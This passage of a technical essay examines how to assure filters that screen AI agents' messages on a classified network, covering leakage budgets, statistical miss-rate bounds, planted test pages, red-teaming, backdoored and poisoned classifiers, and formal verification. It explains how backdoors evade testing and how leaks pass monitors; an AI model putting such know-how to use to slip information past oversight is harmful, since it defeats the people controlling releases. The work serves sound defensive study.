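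Xie and Li also report that OCELOT never exceeded the budget in 22,585 runs, and present this as confirming the ledger's arithmetic. But when they removed some of the safety checks, the reported rate of exceeding the budget rose to as much as 14.3 per cent, which could not happen if the rate were based on the ledger's own total, because the ledger caps that total. The rate therefore seems to be based on comparing measured leakage with the 4-bit limit. If so, the result is more informative than they suggest, though it depends on the models used to measure leakage.

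Recipients who pool their messages learn more. Attackers correctly guessed 1.2 per cent of secrets with one recipient and 11.9 per cent with eight, although all eight shared a single budget.

The developers made these measurements themselves, and they generated the main benchmark from the same kind of rules they used to train the defender, which could have inflated the results. On 200 real tasks that people had labelled independently, leakage rose to 0.61 bits and completion fell to 85 per cent, still better than the other defences. A harder problem for a classified network is that the main benchmark has only eight kinds of secret, such as names, diagnoses and account numbers. Most of these have a recognisable form, but a classified secret may not, for example the fact that somebody is watching a harbour.

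### Choosing from a menu of messages

Xu and colleagues give the agent less freedom to begin with. In their system, Minimum-Necessary Communication (MNC), an application's developer writes software that produces a short menu of possible messages for each request. The menu might include a full explanation, a redacted summary, a single relevant fact and a receipt saying only that the task is done. MNC discards messages that break the rules or lack something the recipient needs, then sends the one with the lowest estimated risk. That message is the minimum only among those on the menu, so MNC can't send "Berth 6 is available" if the software didn't include it.

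Each message also has a *scope*, which states who may use it, for what purpose and for how long, and whether they may forward or store it. A program called a reference monitor checks the scope whenever an agent tries to use the message again. In one test, Xu and colleagues sent the same text with and without enforced scopes. Forbidden reuse succeeded in 99.9 per cent of attempts without enforcement and 0.4 per cent with it. A large difference was to be expected, because nothing in the first system was meant to prevent reuse. Scopes work only within software that the monitor controls, so they cannot stop a relief planner who has read the harbour summary from repeating it to anyone.

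The version of MNC with a cumulative budget charges each message for the increase in estimated risk, given everything already sent:

charge = max(0, risk(history + message) − risk(history)).

In the example of the random digit and the sum, the first page would not count against the budget and the second would count for the full risk, provided that the risk estimate reflected the connection between them. The estimate is a calibrated score, so a budget of 0.5 does not mean half a bit.

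Xu and colleagues tried five budgets on 200 scenarios with each of three language models. In the table, leakage is the percentage-point increase in the best attacker's accuracy at guessing a private fact when it sees the agents' internal messages as well as the public result.

| Budget | Tasks completed | Leakage (points) | System gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42.1% | 1.2 | 24.6% |
| 0.2 | 49.2% | 2.1 | 17.1% |
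| 0.5 | 54.8% | 3.5 | 9.4% |
| 1.0 | 56.7% | 4.8 | 5.2% |
| 2.0 | 56.5% | 6.2 | 4.7% |

Agents that shared everything leaked 32.6 points and completed only 37.3 per cent of their tasks, so every budget improved on having no protection. But MNC without a cumulative budget completed 56.7 per cent, the same as with a budget of 1.0, and leaked less, at 3.5 points. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the menu, and the budget reduced leakage further only when it was tight enough to make many more tasks fail. The comparison is somewhat uncertain, because Xu and colleagues' main results for the budgeted version, 47.3 per cent and 2.6 points, don't match any of the five settings.

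The three models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters each, and more capable agents might complete more tasks or reveal more in their messages. The leakage figures also come from a fixed set of five automated attackers. An attacker who used a different method, or knew more about the users, could do better than all five.

A developer who fixes the exact wording of every message on the menu can set a limit on leaked information that doesn't depend on attackers or risk estimates. If the agent must always send one of eight fixed sentences at a fixed time, each message leaks at most 3 bits and ten messages leak at most 30. An attacker who sees all ten messages then has at most a 1 in 2²²⁶ chance of guessing a 256-bit key.

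## What can testing show about a learned filter?

An organisation that can't limit its releases to a menu of fixed sentences has to rely on a filter that classifies prose, so it needs to know how often the filter misses restricted material. It can run the filter on pages that officials have already judged restricted and count how many it releases. Because a good filter rarely misses, measuring its miss rate takes a great many pages.

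### Three divided by the number of tests

Suppose the filter blocks all *n* restricted pages in a test. Its miss rate may still be above zero, because a filter that misses a small share *p* of restricted pages has a chance of (1 − *p*)^*n* of passing the test without a miss. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

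The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call 3/*n* the 95 per cent upper bound. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who had treated more than 30 patients without seeing a certain complication, since having no cases so far doesn't mean that the risk is zero.

If a filter catches all 3,000 restricted pages in a test, the result supports a claim that it misses at most 0.1 per cent of restricted pages. Supporting a claim of at most one miss in a million would require a test of about 3 million pages, again with no misses. If the filter misses one of the 3,000 pages, the upper bound rises to 0.16 per cent, and if it misses two, the bound rises to 0.21 per cent.

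Small tests are easy to pass by luck. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated that a system that fails 0.1 per cent of the time has a 59 per cent chance of getting through 520 tests without a failure. Kaur also gives a formula for how many tests a decision requires. Suppose an official considers a miss rate of 0.05 per cent acceptable and 0.1 per cent unacceptable, thinks the two are equally likely before testing, and judges that using a bad filter would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay. By Kaur's formula, the official should ask for about 9,200 tests without a miss.

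But restricted pages are scarce. The State Department's 1997 cables included about 2,707 that reviewers had exempted from declassification. Even if the model had caught them all, the bound would have been 0.11 per cent.

Aviation engineers faced a more extreme version of this problem. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered flight software that must fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour missions. Observing one failure would take about 114 years, even with 10,000 copies running at once. A release filter can be tested faster because it doesn't have to run in real time. At a tenth of a second per page, it could process 3 million pages in three and a half days. But somebody must first establish that each page is restricted, which would take 150,000 hours at three minutes a page.

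### What the bound assumes

The rule treats the test pages as independent. Testers who need 3,000 restricted pages may take 120 secrets and have a language model write 25 pages about each. A filter that recognises the night watch on the harbour in one wording will probably recognise it in most of the others, so the 25 pages are worth fewer than 25 tests. In a standard correction that Kaur uses, testers divide *n* by

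1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the size of each group and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the 3,000 pages count as about 880, and the bound rises to 0.34 per cent. If the filter always treats the 25 wordings alike, they count as 120 and the bound is 2.5 per cent. The correction is approximate, but it shows how little a long list of paraphrases may add.

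The test pages must also come from the same distribution as live traffic. Kaur compared two well-known collections of harmful requests with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. On a word-based measure of similarity, requests within the collections scored 0.18 against one another and 0.057 against the real ones. The real requests were ordinary use, however, so the collections may be closer to what attackers write. Without some reason to think that the test resembles live traffic, a clean test puts no bound on the live miss rate, because the filter may fail on the pages that the test left out. Test pages for a classified network are likely to differ greatly from live traffic, because the easiest restricted pages to collect are old and the pages that matter most describe operations that began after the testers finished collecting.

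Finally, the labels must be correct. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 restricted pages resemble the remark about the empty berth, and reviewers don't recognise them as restricted. Those pages never enter the test. If developers trained the filter on the same reviewers' decisions, it may release all 20. The test could then show no misses in 3,000 pages while the true miss rate was at least 2 per cent, twenty times the bound. A larger test would not help, because the same reviewers would leave out the same kind of page.

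### Counting misses in live traffic

Testing on live traffic would avoid the problem of test data that differ from real data, but misses are hard to count in live traffic. Analysts will quickly complain when the filter blocks a harmless summary. When it releases a sensitive page that looks harmless, nobody has a reason to report it, and an adversary who learns something from the page has good reason to keep quiet. The number of reported misses is therefore a poor estimate of the true number.

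Reading a random sample of the released pages gives an unbiased estimate of how many are restricted, but it is slow. In the earlier example of a million items, the filter released about 989,000, of which 10 were restricted. A reviewer who read 1,000 released pages would have about a 1 per cent chance of finding a restricted one. To expect to find one, reviewers would have to read about 99,000 pages, which takes nearly 5,000 hours. Concentrating on pages that scored just below the threshold would miss restricted pages that scored far below it, like the exempt cables in the State Department model's release pile.

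One remedy is for officials to *plant test items*, which are pages containing invented secrets, in the traffic and count how many the filter releases. Software after the filter identifies these pages by their serial numbers and stops them, so the false information doesn't reach the relief planners. Because the officials know how many pages they planted, they can apply the 3/*n* rule. If they plant ten pages a day for 300 days and the filter blocks them all, they get the same bound as from a laboratory test in which it blocks all 3,000 pages.

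Planted pages test the whole route to the boundary, including the label checks and the human reviewers. They would also provide a measured human error rate, which is hard to find elsewhere. But they represent only the leaks that somebody thought of. They must also look real, or a reviewer or a model on the restricted side may learn to recognise them and be careful only with those.

Another remedy estimates the number of unseen restricted pages from two independent reviews. Suppose Team A and Team B read the same batch of pages without seeing each other's marks. Team A finds 90 restricted pages, Team B finds 80, and 72 pages are on both lists. Team B thus found 72 of Team A's 90, or 80 per cent. If Team B also found 80 per cent of all the restricted pages in the batch, its 80 finds imply a total of 100:

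total ≈ 90 × 80 / 72 = 100.

Together the teams found 90 + 80 − 72 = 98 different pages, so they probably missed two. With numbers this small, they could by chance have missed anywhere from none to about six. Officials can then check what the filter did with the 98. If it released three of them, its miss rate on that batch was probably about 3 per cent or more, depending on what it did with any pages that nobody found.

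The calculation depends on the teams making independent mistakes. If the batch also contained 50 remarks like the one about the berth, which neither team could recognise, the lists would not change and the estimate would still be 100. The estimate is too low when both teams tend to miss the same remarks, so they should work in different ways. For example, Team A could read each page by itself, while Team B started from the field reports in the model's input and looked for traces of them.

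In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) study how likely the next item is to fail in a way that testers have never seen. The classic estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, is the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once, divided by the number of tests. If 5,000 tests turned up ten kinds of failure that each occurred once, the chance that the next test shows a new kind is about 10/5,000, or 0.2 per cent.

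The usual confidence bounds for this estimate hold only if the testers fix the number of tests in advance. In practice they check the results as they go and stop when the figure looks good enough, which makes them more likely to stop on a lucky run. Li and colleagues designed a bound that remains valid under such checking. It works like a bet against the claim that new kinds of failure still turn up at a rate of at least *u*. Each test without a new kind of failure multiplies the gambler's money by up to 1 + *u*, and each test that finds one loses the gambler part of the stake. If the claim is true, the money does not grow on average, so reaching 20 times the starting sum is strong evidence against it. For a *u* of 0.1 per cent, a gambler who always bets the maximum and never loses reaches that sum after about 3,000 tests, which matches the 3/*n* rule. The actual method divides the money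 among many bet sizes and starting points, so it needs more tests but can recover from early losses.

Li and colleagues tried the method on records of coding agents, where it gave tighter bounds than a version of the classic estimate corrected for repeated checking. The method still needs a person or program to recognise each failure, so an unnoticed leak like the berth would not be counted as a miss.

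### When an old result expires

A bound applies to one version of the filter and one kind of traffic, and both change. The State Department had to retrain its model for cables only a year newer than the ones in its test. An AI system on a classified network may change faster than that. The table lists events that should trigger a retest.

| Event | Why the old result may no longer hold |
|---|---|
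| Developers retrain the filter or move its threshold | It may decide differently on any page |
| A new model writes the pages, or the old one gets new instructions | Wording, length and level of detail change |
| An operation begins or ends, or officials change the policy | Different pages are now restricted |
| The system gets new sources, topics, languages or file types | The test contained few such pages or none |
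| Somebody confirms a real miss | The filter has a weakness that the test did not show |
| The share of blocked pages rises or falls sharply | Something has changed that nobody reported |

A change of generating model is easy to overlook because the filter stays the same. But a model that writes more fluently may turn "berth 6 empty every night since March" into a remark about spare capacity after dark, and leaks in that form may be new to the filter.

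After retraining, developers can run the old and new versions on last month's traffic, and reviewers can read just the pages that the new version would release but the old one would block. This takes much less work than a full test and often finds the most serious unexpected releases. It doesn't produce a new bound, because it leaves out pages that both versions release and pages that nobody has written yet.

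A full retest also needs fresh pages. If developers train the filter on the pages it missed, a clean second run on the same pages shows only that the filter has learned those pages. An organisation that retests every month with 3,000 new restricted pages needs 36,000 a year, which few will manage. Between full tests, planted pages can detect a sudden failure. If a change causes the filter to miss 10 per cent of restricted pages, ten planted pages a day have a 65 per cent chance of revealing the failure on the first day and a 96 per cent chance within three days.

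### Attackers are not a random sample

Statistical testing estimates how often a filter fails on a certain kind of traffic. *Red-teaming*, in which people deliberately try to defeat the filter, tests whether particular failures exist. If a red team gets one page about the night watch past the filter, the organisation knows that such a page exists but learns almost nothing about how often an honest analyst would write one. Even if the filter passes 3 million tests on ordinary pages, its worst-case error remains unknown.

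If a red-team expert makes 100 attempts, each based on the result of the last, Kaur counts them as one trial. Setting *n* to 100 in the 3/*n* rule would therefore overstate the evidence. To run a second trial, the organisation must start again with different people who know nothing of the earlier attempts.

A failed attack can be valuable evidence if the attackers are good at telling weak filters from strong ones. If a red team defeats 90 per cent of weak filters and 10 per cent of strong ones, its failure to defeat a new filter lowers the odds that the filter is weak by a factor of nine. If weak filters fail 0.1 per cent of passive tests and strong ones fail 0.05 per cent, an organisation would need about 4,400 passive tests to get the same evidence. But if the red team defeats 90 per cent of weak filters and 85 per cent of strong ones, its failure lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5.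 Kaur chose these rates for illustration, and real ones are seldom available.

An organisation can partly measure a red team's ability to find weaknesses by giving it a *positive control*, a filter with a weakness the organisation already knows about. If the team misses that weakness, finding nothing in the real filter provides little reassurance. Even a strong team can miss weaknesses that others later find, as happened with one of Anthropic's filter designs.

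Fixing the failures that a red team finds improves the filter but doesn't show how many remain. Butler and Finelli examined a program whose chance of failing on an input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. The remaining bugs took longer to appear because they were rarer. By extrapolation, reaching the reliability that an aircraft needs would have meant removing 23 bugs, and the last would have taken about 340,000 years to appear in testing.

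### Guidance on testing safeguards

The British government's AI Security Institute proposes five principles for testing the measures that stop people from getting harmful help from an AI system. *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* arranges them as a step-by-step plan. The institute has also called repeat evaluations essential for tracking safeguards over time.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) shows how a developer could turn test results into an argument for deployment. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the example, the developer claims that an AI assistant does not raise a certain risk above a threshold T, and breaks this claim into smaller ones. The tests must be conservative, so that the real safeguards are at least as effective as the tested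 ones. The developer then uses a model to estimate risk from the results, including the risk over the next month or more if the safeguards suddenly stopped working. The last claim is that the safeguards will remain in place and effective throughout the deployment.

Most of this structure would suit a release filter, but the forecast would have to be more pessimistic, because nobody can take back a released page. If the filter in the earlier example stopped working while processing its million items, it would release all 1,000 restricted ones.

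Kaur proposes a form for reporting clean results. It would give the number of tests and failures, what counts as one trial, how closely the test items are related, how often the procedure succeeds against a positive control, and how far the test differs from live use. In nine public documents about advanced AI models, Kaur found only one measured harm rate with exact numbers of both failures and tests. The form comes from a company's research laboratory and has no official standing, but an organisation buying a filter could reasonably demand the same facts from the supplier.

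### A filter from a dishonest supplier

A supplier could fill in every line of that form truthfully and still sell a filter with a *backdoor*, a hidden way to change its decisions. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest supplier can build a classifier that behaves normally on ordinary inputs but changes its decision when somebody with a secret key slightly alters the input. In the paper's example, a bank buys a classifier to approve loans, and the supplier secretly sells applicants tiny changes to their details that guarantee approval. In the harbour case, a disloyal analyst might buy the key and adjust a few unimportant details of a summary so that the filter released it.

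One version of the theorem applies to any classifier. It uses digital signatures, which are easy to produce with a key and practically impossible to forge without one. Unless they can break the signature scheme, customers who can only submit pages and see the decisions cannot find even one page on which the altered filter differs from an unaltered one. A test of 3 million pages that finds no differences is therefore no evidence that the backdoor is absent. Someone who inspected the filter's code might still notice it.

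The stronger version holds even if the customer has the complete filter and its training data. The supplier uses the agreed training method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from. Detecting this would require solving mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are too hard for any practical computer. But the proof covers only two simple kinds of classifier, built from randomly chosen features, and does not extend to filters based on large language models. Both versions also require an input long enough to hold the change, and a form with 5 million possible versions is far too short to contain a secure signature.

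Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted supplier must assume it may have a backdoor. Further training does not reliably remove a backdoor, because their signature-based one can survive it. The customer could supply the random numbers used in training and demand a mathematical proof that the supplier ran the training as agreed. This works when the supplier provides only computing power, but it is much harder when the customer is also paying for the supplier's expertise. An organisation that trains its own filter only partly avoids the problem, because it will usually start from someone else's language model.

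An attacker who can corrupt only the training examples has less power than a supplier. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studied backdoors that enter a model only through false labels, as might happen if somebody altered the records of reviewers' past decisions. The model must learn from examples which inputs should trigger such a backdoor. A defender who has the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and learn the same rule. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models, no backdoor was both effective and impossible to reconstruct. However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, which an organisation that suspects nothing won't have.

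It may also be possible to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers, wrapping round at a fixed limit as a clock does, and gives wrong answers for 15 per cent of inputs. To find *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, has the program compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then has it add the two results. All three answers are right about 61 per cent of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result almost always gives the right sum. An attacker who has corrupted the answer for one particular *x* and *y* gains nothing, because the program is hardly ever given those two numbers to add.

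The method works because addition lets the user replace one question with several random ones and combine the answers. The 2024 paper proves similar results for classifiers when the correct answers closely follow certain simple mathematical functions, such as a weighted sum of the inputs, and describes its evidence as preliminary. The rule for deciding whether a page reveals the night watch is unlikely to be that simple, and there is no obvious way to break a question about one summary into questions about random ones.

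## Can a learned filter be proved correct?

Testing checks a filter only on the pages that somebody runs through it, while a mathematical proof can cover every possible input. Engineers have produced such proofs for some conventional filters, but each proof depends on an exact description of what the filter should accept.

### Filters that come with a proof

These proofs usually concern a *parser*, the part of a guard that reads a message and splits it into fields. Programmers write most parsers by hand, and attackers exploit the mistakes. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (Iammongkol, Huang and Eyers, 2026) lists four flaws in firewall products where the policy was right but the code parsed the request incorrectly. In one of them, two components interpreted the same web address differently, which let strangers bypass the login.

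A tool called EverParse prevents this kind of mistake by generating the parser. A developer writes a precise description of the format, and EverParse turns it into C code with a proof that the code accepts exactly the messages that fit the description.

Iammongkol and colleagues used EverParse to build a gate that decides whether a web request may go through. Each rule names an address, the permitted kinds of request, a minimum role and any special permissions. One rule might let administrators change the settings at an address, while another lets operators only read them. Software packs the rules, the request and the user's role into a block of 75 bytes, and the generated code scans the block once. They proved that the code accepts the block if and only if the written decision rule would accept the request. This holds for every request, every user and every set of up to eight rules.

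The 245-line format description became about 4,000 lines of C, which the automatic prover Z3 checked. An administrator can edit a rule without a new proof because the theorem covers every rule the language can express.

In their proof, Iammongkol and colleagues assume that the C compiler and the proof tools work correctly, that a small piece of code copies the bytes in the right order, and that the login system has given each user the right role. Their rules can't include patterns such as "any address that starts with /reports", because the generated code never rereads the input. They claim only that the gate enforces the policy, not that the policy is secure.

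A verified format can also leave less room for hidden messages. *Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic* (2025), which covers the data format CBOR, faults an earlier verified library for not proving *non-malleability*, the property that each message has only one valid encoding. If a format allowed two encodings of the same depth, a tampered program could hide one bit in the choice between them.

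DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded similar work in its Cyber Assured Systems Engineering (CASE) programme. Hardin and Slind, who worked on CASE, warned in an abstract listed on the research site CPS-VO that carelessly written message-handling code can give attackers more ways in. CASE engineers start with a model of the whole system and use tools to insert components such as filters. Cofer explains in *CASE overview* that each inserted component comes with a formal contract for its behaviour, code that implements the contract, and evidence for the system's assurance case.

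In *Synthesis of Verified Architectural Components for Critical Systems*, Hardin, Slind and colleagues describe how to build such components for seL4, a very small operating system kernel that isolates programs from one another. Open Secura documents one filter of this type, which compares each message with a *regular expression*, a text pattern written in compact notation. For example, a pattern of one or two digits, a decimal point and one more digit accepts a depth of "11.5" but rejects "11.5 at night". Slind's pattern matcher comes with a proof, and another tool translates it into CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler. A separate program generates the code that receives messages and passes them to the matcher, so users must either trust that code or verify it separately.

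The kernel's job is to stop other programs from sending data around the filter. *The seL4 verification project* (Trustworthy Systems) reports proofs that seL4 enforces data integrity and controls the flow of information between programs. On some processors, the proofs extend to the compiled code. But *Making the (Software) TCB Trustworthy* (Heiser, 2019) reported that nobody had yet verified how the kernel starts up, and that the proofs did not rule out timing channels, the kind of leak that the Pump was designed to limit.

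Engineers could use these methods to build a verified filter for the harbour form. The remarks field would still allow any short text, so the theorem would guarantee that the filter accepts the remark about the empty berth.

### The missing specification

To prove a learned filter correct in the same way, engineers would need to formalise the statement "the filter blocks every page that reveals something restricted". Blocking is easy to formalise because the filter is a program, but nobody has a formal definition of "reveals something restricted", which depends on what the words mean, what the reader already knows and what is currently secret.

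Officials could use reviewers' past decisions as the definition of a correct decision, but that definition would cover only pages that somebody has reviewed. A proof about those pages would show no more than testing the filter on them. If officials could write the definition as a program that runs fast enough, they could use that program instead of a learned filter.

The number of possible texts is another obstacle. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a claim about every text in a set is practical to verify only if the set has a compact formal description, such as a regular expression. A verifier that can only submit texts and observe the filter's decisions may have to test every text in the set. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ possible twenty-word texts.

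Researchers therefore prove something weaker, usually that small changes to an input don't change the decision. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the general form. Let *N* be the network, *X* a set of inputs around some starting input, and *S* the set of unsafe outputs. The verifier must show that

*N*(*x′*) is not in *S*, for every *x′* in *X*.

For a release filter, the starting input could be a page that the filter blocks, *X* the set of slightly altered versions of that page, and *S* the set of scores low enough for release. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Verifiers for large networks are therefore usually *sound* but *incomplete*. Barring bugs, they never certify a false claim, but they may fail to certify a true one.

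### Carrying ranges through a network

The most common method is *bound propagation*. The verifier replaces each input with a range of values and works out the range of every later number in the network, up to the final score.

Consider a tiny filter with two inputs and two neurons. The inputs *x₁* and *x₂* are numbers that represent a page, and each neuron outputs zero whenever its sum is negative:

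```
a     = max(0, x1 + x2)
b     = max(0, x1 - x2)
score = a - b - 0.5
```

The filter blocks a page if the score is above zero. The table shows the network's calculations for one page, first with the page's exact values and then with two sizes of permitted change.

| Quantity | Exact page | Inputs may change by 0.05 | Inputs may change by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x₁* | 0.7 | 0.65 to 0.75 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
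| *x₂* | 0.4 | 0.35 to 0.45 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| *a* | 1.1 | 1.0 to 1.2 | 0.9 to 1.3 |
| *b* | 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Score | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.5 | −0.1 to 0.7 |

The lowest score in each column combines the lowest *a* with the highest *b*. With changes of up to 0.05, the score is always at least 0.1. The verifier has therefore proved, with a few additions, that the filter blocks all of the infinitely many versions of the page in that range.

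With changes of up to 0.1, the range includes negative scores, so the verifier can't certify the page, even though the filter would block every version. The lowest *a* requires *x₁* to be 0.6 and the highest *b* requires it to be 0.8, so the two can't occur together. Simple ranges don't capture that *a* and *b* both depend on *x₁*.

A *zonotope* preserves it. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a zonotope as a centre point plus movement in several directions, each controlled by a number between −1 and 1. If *e₁* and *e₂* are those numbers, then

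*x₁* = 0.7 + 0.1*e₁* and *x₂* = 0.4 + 0.1*e₂*,
*a* = 1.1 + 0.1*e₁* + 0.1*e₂*,
*b* = 0.3 + 0.1*e₁* − 0.1*e₂*,
score = *a* − *b* − 0.5 = 0.3 + 0.2*e₂*.

The two *e₁* terms cancel, so the score lies between 0.1 and 0.5 and the verifier can certify the page.

This example is easy because both neurons stay above zero. If a neuron's sum could be either positive or negative, the verifier must approximate its output or consider the two cases separately. Twenty such neurons can produce more than a million combinations. Approximations save time, but their errors build up from layer to layer, and in a large language model the final range may be too wide to prove anything.

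### Voting over noisy copies

*Randomised smoothing* doesn't require analysing the network's internals. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) showed how to apply it to any classifier that remains accurate when random noise is added to its inputs. The software makes many copies of an input, adds different noise to each and runs the classifier on all of them. The most common answer becomes the decision of a new, smoothed classifier.

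Suppose there are two possible answers, and the winning one has probability *p* when the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The decision then stays the same for every input closer than

*R* = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If *p* is 0.99, *R* is about 2.33σ.

This is because moving the input by a distance *d* moves all its noisy copies by *d*. In the worst case, the probability of the winning answer falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ), which is 91 per cent when *p* is 0.99 and *d* equals σ. The answer still has a majority as long as *d* is less than *R*.

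The software has to estimate *p* from a sample, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, the 3/*n* rule for clean tests gives a *p* of at least 0.997 and a radius of about 2.75σ. With 100,000 copies, the radius rises only to about 4σ. Adding more noise also increases the radius, but too much makes the input unrecognisable and lowers *p*.

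Cohen and colleagues obtained a certified accuracy of 49 per cent on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, at a radius of 0.5. This means that for 49 per cent of the test images, the answer was right and no change within that radius could alter it. The radius is small, allowing one colour value of one pixel to change by half its full range, or all 150,528 values in a typical input image by about a third of one brightness step. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), noise of this kind can certify only a round region, and researchers have also proved limits on what smoothing can achieve.

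The certificate shows that a decision is stable, but a wrong decision can be stable too. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses the same certification procedure to measure the strength of attacks, by finding how much further an altered input can change while the classifier provably keeps giving the wrong answer. If a filter releases the remark about the berth, smoothing might certify that the filter would release every similar remark.

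Votes can also protect a filter against corrupted training data. Developers split the data into separate parts and train one model on each. A changed record affects only one model, so it can move at most one vote from the winner to the runner-up. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) gives the rule that *k* changes can't alter the decision if the winner leads by at least 2*k* + 1 votes. If 70 of 101 models vote to block a page and 31 vote to release it, the lead is 39, so 19 changes to the data couldn't alter the decision. The method is harder to apply to a filter that rewrites pages, because changing one word affects the probabilities of all the words after it.

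### Small edits and large changes of meaning

Both methods for altered inputs were first developed for data such as images, where a tiny change to every pixel leaves the picture looking the same. A word can't be changed by a small numerical amount, so a writer must either replace the whole word or leave it alone.

One approach is to list acceptable substitutes for each word and certify the filter for every combination. If each word in a twenty-word remark has five substitutes, there are about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ versions, too many to test one by one. A verifier can instead draw a box around the numbers that represent each word and its substitutes, then carry these boxes through the network. Researchers have published work on certified word substitutions since 2019. The guarantee covers only the listed substitutes, not remarks with a different structure.

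A small edit can also change the correct decision. "Staff wash the berth every night" is harmless, but "Staff watch the berth every night" reveals the secret. A certificate that the filter treats both sentences the same would prove that it gets one of them wrong. And two pages can reveal the same secret without sharing a word. Officials want the same decision for pages that reveal the same things, which is different from stability under small edits.

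*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) cites experiments in which small edits that preserved the meaning changed a language classifier's decision. A certificate could prove that no edit on a given list would change the decision for a given page. That stability would be an improvement, and the certificate could also rule out a planted backdoor that works through those edits.

### What verifiers could handle by 2026

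An annual competition measures the progress of verification tools. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025: *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 report lists 13 tools (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026: *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, either by proving the claim or by finding a counterexample.

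The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest, an image classifier, was tested on only 18 problems, all about small changes to pixels, and the winner proved all of them. The main track also included networks that classify malware, with up to 1.5 million parameters, and the winner settled all 150 of those problems. Two vision transformers, which use the same basic design as language models, were harder even though each had fewer than 80,000 parameters, and the winner settled 123 of their 200 problems. Another tool reported proofs for all 200, but it gave wrong answers on other tasks, and this task was poorly suited to exposing false proofs.

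The task closest to a release filter was safeNLP. Its designers suggest that small verified classifiers could screen text before it reaches a larger system. They took sentences from two collections, one about whether a chatbot admits to being a machine and one about medical questions. They varied each sentence by changing letters and words or by having a language model rephrase it. An existing language model turned every version into 30 numbers. The verifier had to show that a network with about 4,000 parameters gave the right answer everywhere in the smallest box containing all versions of a sentence.

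The two best tools settled all 1,080 problems. They proved 418 claims and refuted 662, so the classifier failed somewhere in 61 per cent of the boxes, despite special training to resist such failures. Some of these failures may be harmless, because a box also contains points that don't correspond to any sentence. The proofs don't cover rephrasings that fall outside the box, or the language model that produced the 30 numbers.

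Training a network to be easier to verify can make it less accurate. The competition included image classifiers trained in this way for a standard ten-class task. When verifiers allowed changes of 2/255 to each pixel value, the networks classified about 84 per cent of ordinary images correctly, and verifiers could certify 60 to 66 per cent. When verifiers allowed changes of 8/255, accuracy fell to about 57 per cent and the certified share to about 35 per cent.

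Verifiers have bugs too. Eight of the 13 tools gave a wrong answer or lacked a valid counterexample at least once, including the winner, which did so once. Most tools also treat the filter's arithmetic as exact, but computers round numbers, so a score very close to the threshold may fall on the other side when the filter runs. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require each tool to produce a proof that other software can check.

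Proof methods still mostly cannot handle full-size language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports certified bounds for the attention calculations in the first two layers of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. This is a considerable technical advance, but a filter's decision depends on all its layers.

In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by verifying only the final step. They trained three classifiers to detect harmful text, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. The final step of each classifier takes a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers, as Anthropic's probe does, and converts it to a score between 0 and 1. Kezins and colleagues recorded the internal numbers for 10,000 toxic texts and drew boxes around them, with each box giving a range for every number. To find the lowest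 score in a box, they multiplied each weight by whichever end of the number's range gave the smaller product, then added up the products.

Every box contained a point that the classifier would let through. This result is less informative than it sounds, because some of the toxic texts used to draw the boxes scored as low as 0.002, and a box containing a text the classifier already misses is certain to fail the test.

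Kezins and colleagues also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the toxic texts and calculated how much of each distribution lay above the classifier's threshold. The table compares this "certified" share with the classifiers' results on 200 other texts. The balanced threshold is set by weighing both kinds of error, and the strict one is low enough to catch every toxic text in the test. For Llama, the two thresholds are the same.

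| Classifier and threshold | Toxic texts blocked, of 100 | Harmless texts blocked, of 100 | "Certified" share |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, balanced | 86 | 6 | 55% |
| BERT, strict | 100 | 59 | 100% |
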